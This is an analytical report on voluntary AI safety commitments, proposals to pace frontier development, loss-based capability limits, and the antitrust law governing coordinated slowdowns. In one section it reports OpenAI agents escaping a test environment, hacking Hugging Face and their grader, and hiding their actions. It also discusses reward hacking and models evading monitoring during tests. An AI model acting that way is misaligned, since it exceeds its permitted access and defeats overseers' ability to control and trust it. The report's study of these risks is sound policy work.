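Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from older dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. These criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke its word. But most of the frameworks failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would stop development, a gap that bears directly on the Seoul promise.

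Companies can also change their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. It argued, and may well be right, that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, but it kept the promise only until a pause became a realistic possibility.

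Google's experience suggests that a company faces few consequences for breaking its commitments. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published the accompanying safety information only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The dispute went no further because the signatories to the commitments had not appointed anyone to decide who was right.

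### The Frontier Model Forum and the Chinese commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. For example, if one company finds a way to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it can warn the others before anyone tries the same method on their models.

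Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also begun using the forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors that trained models on the output of American ones. This gives members a commercial reason to stay, but it also makes the forum unlikely to bring in Chinese developers. The forum's information exchange resembles the one at INPO, the American nuclear operators' safety body, but the forum has no visiting inspectors, scores or regulator backing it.

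In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, which works closely with a government research academy. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data, disclose models' abilities and limits, and support research on frontier risks. Much of this matches what American companies had promised the White House, but the Chinese text had no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model. By mid-2025 the commitments had 22 signatories, and the alliance had revised them to put more emphasis on international cooperation.

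A company's nationality is a weak predictor of how seriously it takes such promises. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published grades that independent experts had given eight companies for their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) received a D and Alibaba a D−. Meta and xAI, both American, also received a D. The grades depend partly on disclosure, which puts companies that publish little at a disadvantage.

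In the United States and China, the voluntary commitments remain separate from binding law. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment, mainly to control content. By 2026, no organization was checking American and Chinese companies against a common standard, though the Chinese company Zhipu had signed the same commitments as OpenAI in 2024.

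### The call to slow down

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a contained test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the program that graded them and hid what they were doing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He suggested that AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Some OpenAI researchers went further and signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed. The same day, the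 company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, as Constantin noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026).

A week later Anthropic's chief executive published the most detailed case for pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and this development could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The second is that a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could do far more damage. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

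He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take long enough to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that training halts.

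His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

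Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The second step needs government support partly because antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to pause, as Felstead explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). The third step would take place between governments, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip controls on China in the meantime.

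Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei that development should slow, Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The agreement did not oblige any of them to slow down. According to Martin, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are each unwilling to do so alone without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Each company's restraint depends on the others', which is the problem Fudenberg and Koh model. Amodei's further conditions were that American companies should not lose their lead by slowing down, and that any deal with China should be verifiable.

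Altman did accept one setback for his own company, saying safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market flotation. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the leaders called for a slowdown.

### A common limit on capability

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a number that companies could use to decide when to stop. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) starts from the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token. Researchers measure how well it has learned with a quantity called loss:

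loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test passage, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A better predictor has a lower loss. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

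OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 has measured it on internal code kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, those scores are equivalent to giving every correct token a 37% and a 47% chance, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Like the earlier changes, this one would look tiny to anyone who saw only the score.

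Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They would then set the next limit in the same way. Fauchet reports in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026) that Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. But Pachocki did not say that OpenAI would stop at any particular score if its rivals carried on.

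Limiting loss is attractive partly because a company can measure loss before it knows what a model can do. If a dangerous ability appears unexpectedly, a test designed to find it may come too late, but a limit on loss would apply whatever the ability was. Finke had the same difficulty in defining when to raise a cap on compute. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on loss also accounts for better algorithms, because a more efficient training method lowers loss just as a larger cluster does.

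Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. In an invented example, two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −126 for both. One model divides the passage into 180 tokens and has a loss of 0.70, while the other divides it into 150 and has a loss of 0.84, so a limit of 0.75 would stop only the first.

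Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that difference. The companies would still need to test on the same text, and each now tests on its own private code. A public test wouldn't work for long, because the text would end up in training data and models would memorise it. Someone all the companies trusted would have to keep a secret test and run it on their unreleased models.

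Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but gave three reasons why loss alone would be a poor limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on loss could even stop a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of 137 against o3's 149, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange.

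Companies could also cheat easily. Kaplan thinks a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he believes may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that earns rewards by exploiting a faulty environment may learn to cheat elsewhere.

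Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are more closely related to the danger, but they lack much of what made Pachocki's number attractive, because testers have to choose the tasks and a model that can evade monitoring may be able to hide that ability during a test. Using Pachocki's number together with Kaplan's measures is probably better than using either alone, if only because a company would have to manipulate several measures at once.

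AI companies have not agreed on a stopping point, although Pachocki said in an interview published on 7 December that they "must establish" one, according to The Rupture Brief.

### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei also moved from describing steps to outlining a law. He suggests that it include five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and describes its other voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise.

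The essay also argues that one company can improve the others by example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, rivals become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

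The mechanism is plausible, because a few hundred researchers can make a large difference to a frontier company. But the evidence for it is Amodei's recollection, and the practices that spread this way are probably those that rivals can adopt with little sacrifice. Amodei still considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. His proposed speed limits would bind Anthropic fully only if Congress passed them.

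### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

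The two-page accord sets out four layers of control, as Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and after release. It should watch for risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and make sure models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive both sets of reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

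The accord focuses more than the 2023 commitments did on what happens inside a company before release. This matters: the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, so rules that applied only to released models would not have covered it. But the accord has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high, and a company could follow all four layers without slowing its training.

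The accord creates no legal duties. Its text says Congress or regulators may eventually turn the measures into law, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

At first the commitments had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on a timetable at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They will hire auditors to "monitor model safety", according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the timetable sets no deadline for an auditor to finish anything, as Stan points out. The companies will also write their own minimum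 standards.

The table separates these promises from the proposals that Amodei and Pachocki made the same autumn.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Promised by Anthropic, and work has begun | None given |
| Internal team to monitor model safety | Promised by the six signatories | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor hired | Promised by the six signatories | 31 December 2026 |
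| Plan and timetable for technical controls announced | Promised by the six signatories | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards in place | Promised by the six signatories | 31 January 2027 |
| Board committee meets to review compliance | An aim of the six signatories | 31 January 2027 |
| Common capability limits | Proposed by Pachocki | None |
| Federal law with speed limits | Proposed by Amodei | None |
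| Coordination with China on AI safety | Proposed by Amodei, for governments to negotiate | None |

Every promise with a deadline concerns how a company supervises itself. None of the promises limits how capable a company's models may become or how fast they improve.

The auditors could repeat a weakness of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, where companies paid outsiders to confirm that a management system existed. Under the accord, auditors are meant to go further and assess whether the controls work. But if a company's minimum standard is low, an auditor may truthfully report that the company meets it.

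### Should companies police themselves?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to his plan. Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for slower development, and it had not delayed its initial public offering. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they hindered it. The law Amodei wants would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather see an existing regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

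Karpf is particularly sceptical about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and they fear heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are checking. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

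The Enron comparison applies to mandatory checks as well as voluntary ones. American law required Enron to have an outside auditor, and Arthur Andersen still failed, partly because Enron was such a valuable client. A legal duty to admit evaluators would therefore not be enough if companies could choose and pay them. The accord has this problem, since the six companies will hire their own auditors.

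Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is only partly fair. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei had called for the government to be able to block dangerous AI. In his September essay he asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and his November essay was largely about legislation. But a company can favour regulation and still benefit from having written the first draft of the rules, as DuPont did with its preference for a slow phase-out of CFCs.

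Companies have knowledge that any regulator would need. Before Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, no official could have proposed a limit based on them. Kaplan used results from Anthropic's tests to identify the main weaknesses of that limit within two weeks. Companies can also make promises quickly in response to events. The accord came less than three weeks after Amodei's first essay, whereas the European Union took three years to adopt its AI Act.

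AI companies' expertise is a reason to consult them, but not to let them decide how much risk everyone else should bear. OpenAI's engineers may know best how loss relates to capability, but they have no special authority to judge whether a faster cure for a disease justifies a given chance of catastrophe, and they own shares whose value depends on the answer. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes giving that decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. This would address the conflict of interest, but the assembly could not make a company obey without a government's backing.

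Fauchet, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, also distrusts self-policing, because voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them". He proposes that the leading companies agree on limits and ways to verify them, and that the agreement then be taken to Washington, Beijing and Brussels. Methane reporting followed a similar path, with oil companies helping to develop a standard that the European Union then built into law. This approach could work for measurements such as loss, but it is less promising for the limits themselves, since companies would choose how strictly governments later restrained them.

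### What breaking a promise would cost

The current promises fall short of the deterrence condition, p × L > G, in different ways.

The deadlines are the easiest promises to enforce. If Meta has hired no auditor by January, journalists and the White House will probably find out. The accord carries no penalties for missing a date, as Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026), but hiring an auditor is a small burden compared with annoying the president. Most of the companies will probably do it on time, but that will show almost nothing about whether they would keep a more demanding promise.

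A promise to finish safety work before release is more expensive to keep. Suppose skipping some of that work lets a company release a model a month early, the extra month is worth $2 billion, and outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out. To deter the company, discovery would have to cost it more than $4 billion. If bad publicity lost it only $500 million in contracts, better auditing alone would not deter it, because even certain discovery would cost less than the company gained.

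A fine could add to the loss, but existing fines are small. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that does not follow its own published framework. That is 0.05% of the gain in the example, and a company can avoid the penalty by rewriting its framework first. The US government could also refuse to buy from a company that broke its promises, which might be a bigger loss. But in its public dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Department of Defense was objecting to limits the company wanted to keep rather than to any broken promise.

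Investors could impose a much larger penalty. A 1% fall in the value of a trillion-dollar company is $10 billion, which would be more than enough to deter cheating in the example, even with a 50% chance of discovery. However, AI stocks fell when company leaders called for a slowdown, which suggests investors worry more about lost growth than about broken safety promises. They would probably punish a company whose model caused a disaster, but the shares of a company that cut corners and got away with it might rise.

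Employees may also press companies to keep their promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control future superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received that much. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities and joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team and continued to grow. Losing respected researchers to a rival harms a company, which fits Amodei's account of how companies compete for staff, but it was not enough to make OpenAI keep its promise.

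A common capability limit would carry a stronger penalty than any of these. If one company crossed the limit, the others would no longer have a reason to respect it, and the violator would lose the benefits of joint restraint. In the first section's example, that threat was enough to deter company A from cheating if the chance of detection exceeded about 44%. But the threat works only if rivals notice the violation, and they could not rely on a loss score that each company calculated on its own secret code, especially if a developer could easily make the score look worse.

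OpenAI's restraint is hard to assess for the same reason. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". If that is true, OpenAI gave up more than any deadline in the accord requires. But The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier or government overseer named in the essay, so a rival deciding whether to pause in return would have had to trust OpenAI's account.

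## Competition law and agreements between rival companies

Each leading AI company wants some assurance that its rivals will slow down if it does, but an agreement providing that assurance might be illegal. Competition law, known as antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between rivals because companies that coordinate can charge more or improve their products less than they would if they feared losing customers to each other. A company can legally slow down on its own, but the companies say this would put them at too great a disadvantage.

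### How courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, or "per se". If rivals agree to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less, a plaintiff only has to prove that they made the agreement, and the rivals can't defend it by pointing to its benefits.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies must then show that it also helped competition, for instance by producing something that none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have brought the same benefit.

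This test leaves little room for safety arguments. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978 without deciding whether that was true. The Court reasoned that if competition is dangerous, it is up to Congress to change the law. AI companies that defended a slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

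European law has more room for such arguments. Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it expressly mentions limits on "technical development". Article 101(3) then exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
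4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The companies must prove all four, and they can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they misjudge this. But the benefits can include benefits to society at large. In 2000 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits were worth more than seven times the extra amount buyers would pay.

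### Incident reports, a common test and a cap

Suppose several AI companies agree to tell one another whenever a model breaks out of a test environment, and how it did so. Both American and European law would probably allow this, because each company remains free to compete as hard as it likes. But the reports could also reveal information that weakens competition. If one company writes that its next model escaped twice and will therefore launch in June instead of March, its rivals learn that they can relax until June. An independent body could collect the reports and remove release dates, prices and customers' names before passing them on.

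A shared safety test is a technical standard, and American courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason. The companies would face fairly little legal risk if they published the test, let any developer use it and each decided for itself what to do about a bad result. An agreement not to release any model that fails is riskier, because it commits each company to withhold a product and could keep a smaller rival out of the market. The washing machine decision suggests that such an agreement might still qualify for an exemption in Europe, provided the models that pass still compete with one another.

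A cap on training or a joint delay of releases is much harder to defend. Governments have twice pursued carmakers for similar agreements. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American manufacturers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, so that none of them would clean it better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the scheme. The companies had not fixed prices, and the Commission did not object to their standardising the neck of the tank.

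Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back one that may endanger it. This difference might persuade a European regulator, but the companies would still have to satisfy Article 101(3). They would need to argue that preventing a catastrophe counts as progress and give evidence that consumers benefit, even though experts disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is. They would also have to show that nothing milder than a cap would work. If every leading developer joined, they would no longer compete on the quality that many customers care about most, though they could still compete on price and reliability.

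An American judge might treat a cap agreed between rival companies as a limit on output and rule it illegal outright, or might decide that such an unfamiliar arrangement needs a full analysis of its effects on competition. Even then, the companies would have to deal with National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for restricting competition. They could reasonably argue that a cap helps the market grow because customers will buy more AI if they trust it, but this would be difficult to prove.

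### The subscribers' lawsuit

An American court may soon have to consider some of these issues. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They want to represent subscribers across the United States. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on a single claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

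The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis accepted it by replying with approval the same day. They also allege that company representatives had been meeting since July. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

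Subscription prices have not risen, but the plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay partly for continuing improvements, so paying the same price for slower progress amounts to an overcharge. To use invented figures, if 40 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $480 million. American law triples such damages, to $1.44 billion in this example, and a plaintiff may collect the whole sum from any one of the companies. However, the plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product yet. This seriously weakens their claim for damages, but is less of a problem for their request that the court forbid the agreement.

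They must also show that the companies made an agreement. Rivals may lawfully react in the same way to the same essay, and Musk's reply, "Dario is right", did not commit SpaceXAI to anything. Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, admitting evaluators, but not to slowing down by a particular amount. The private talks may matter more, because a court could order the companies to disclose what they discussed.

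By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, none of which had yet responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court set the first case conference for 23 December. No judge had ruled on the claims or certified a class of subscribers.

The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding among themselves how to address the safety concerns, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They don't allege that the concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption.

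### A waiver, an exemption or guidance

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, where he wrote that the government need not take part in talks between the companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. The plaintiffs now cite Amodei's remark as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's as a sign that they went ahead anyway.

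Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they were talking about different things. Under existing law, companies can probably admit evaluators and compare test results, but they may not be able to agree to limit the speed of progress. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

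The request for protection met opposition in Washington. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies may also have privately sought something broader than Amodei's waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described approaches to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. An exemption had some support in Congress, where senators had tried earlier in 2026 to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

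In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown for safety needed special protection from antitrust law. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the Justice Department or the FTC would help. Some suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. One feared that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend guidance. Another wanted binding safety regulation instead, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

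Companies currently have little guidance. In its final weeks, the Biden administration withdrew the two agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, issued in 2000, without replacing them. CEI, a free-market think tank, complained about this and asked for new guidelines that cover AI safety. The agencies were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm from such uncertainty is invisible, because it consists of joint projects that companies never start, and Lawfare makes the same argument about AI safety. The argument is plausible, but the harm is hard to measure, and the talks that Lehane confirmed show that uncertainty did not deter everyone.

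The experts' preferred remedy, a letter from the Justice Department, is also incomplete. It would reassure companies about action by the department, but it would not bind state governments or private plaintiffs, and *Buist* is a private lawsuit. Firm protection against such a suit has to come from a statute.

### How oil companies get permission to cooperate

Oil companies have had such a statute since 1975. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrialised countries founded after the oil embargo of 1973–74, coordinates its members' response to supply emergencies. Its original plan was to share out oil during a severe shortage, which required knowing where tankers were going and which companies could divert them. If a shortage hit Japan, for example, a company with a cargo bound for Rotterdam might offer to send it to Yokohama. Without supervision, rivals could use the same information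 to divide customers among themselves.

The US Energy Policy and Conservation Act lets oil companies join a government-approved voluntary agreement to help the International Energy Agency (IEA), and gives them a legal defence for what they do under it. Meetings of the companies' advisory board are closed to the public but open to the Departments of Energy, Justice and State, the FTC, congressional committees, the IEA and the European Commission. The companies must keep a full record, with a verbatim transcript where practicable, and deposit it with the Department of Energy. The attorney general can amend the agreement or revoke it at any time, which ends the protection for anything the companies do afterwards.

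To use the defence, a company sued by a customer must prove that it acted in good faith and followed the rules. It loses the defence if the customer proves that the company's purpose was to injure competition.

That law covers only petroleum. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows a similar arrangement in any industry if the government finds a threat to national defence, which includes the protection of critical infrastructure. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic.

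| | Oil companies and the IEA | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | International oil supply emergencies | Threats to national defence or preparedness, in any industry |
| Approval | Attorney general, after consulting the FTC | Attorney general, after consulting the FTC, and only if no less anticompetitive plan would do |
| Records | Full record of meetings and other communications | Participants keep their records for five years |
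| Who can stop it | Attorney general | Attorney general or the sponsoring agency |
| Duration | Continuing, but open to revocation | Five years, then renewal |

The president could therefore sponsor an AI agreement without new legislation. An agency would have to argue that runaway models threaten power grids or banks, an argument that has been easier to make since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The act would readily cover an agreement to share incident reports or run joint tests. A cap would be harder to justify, because it would hold back a product for years, whereas the oil and pandemic agreements helped companies get scarce goods to people who needed them for the length of an emergency. Those two precedents are good evidence about procedure and show that rivals can exchange sensitive information under supervision, but in neither case did the government protect an agreement to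 produce less.

Informal approval from officials does not give companies immunity from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The companies argued that government officials had known about the scheme and encouraged it. The Court replied that Congress had provided a way to obtain immunity, which the companies had not used. The White House accord of September 2026, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, probably gives them no defence either.

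### Four carmakers and California

Companies can also each make an agreement with a government instead of with one another. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted a plan from California's air regulator to cut the emissions of their new cars by about 3.7% a year. The Trump administration wanted looser national standards. The president attacked the companies on Twitter in August, and that month the Justice Department began to investigate whether they had illegally coordinated. It closed the case in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, an official in its antitrust division, later told Congress that political appointees had ordered the investigation the day after the president's tweets. The department's internal ethics office had found nothing improper.

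The carmakers' legal position was strong if each had negotiated separately with California, because no company's promise depended on another's. AI companies could likewise each accept a regulator's limit on how fast they develop AI. But a company that will slow down only if its rivals do wants its promise to depend on theirs, and that dependence makes an agreement suspect. The regulator could create the dependence by offering every company identical terms that take effect once all have signed, though a court might then ask whether the companies had agreed among themselves.

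The case also shows how an administration can use competition law against companies whose restraint it dislikes. The investigation lasted about five months and found nothing to prosecute, but it discouraged other manufacturers from joining the agreement with California. American politicians later made the same legal threat against the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. If an AI agreement depended on one attorney general's approval, the next could oppose it, and a company deciding whether to slow down would have to allow for that risk.

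### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, say they think the AI companies want an exemption in order to profit. They call the request "a ruse" and suggest other ways to structure safety talks. The danger exists even if the companies are sincere, because a pact could save them money. Suppose four companies each spend $40 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with one another. If all of them cut this to $30 billion, each saves $10 billion and loses no customers. Executives who thought AI was harmless would still gladly sign such a pact, so executives' enthusiasm for one is poor evidence that the public needs it.

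Companies have used safety standards to keep out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep a rival plastic product out of an influential American fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected the plastic product by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held the steel conduit makers liable. An AI standard might similarly require tests that Google can easily afford but a start-up can't.

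Those who favour some protection reply that the oil agreement already has suitable safeguards: supervised meetings, complete records and a defence that fails if the purpose was to injure competition. An AI version could add a ban on discussing prices, seats for smaller developers and customers, and an expiry date. These safeguards would make a deal on prices or customers much harder to hide. They would do less to prevent a standard that favours the largest companies, because the supervising officials may know less about AI than the people they supervise. Independent technical staff would help more with that problem than additional records would.

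For these reasons, a slowdown led only by industry is unlikely to last. Companies can warn one another about incidents without much help from the state. But the more an agreement would restrain the race, the more they need a government to approve and supervise it, or to impose the limit itself. Companies that followed a limit set by Congress would simply be obeying the law, and American courts allow rivals to lobby together for one.

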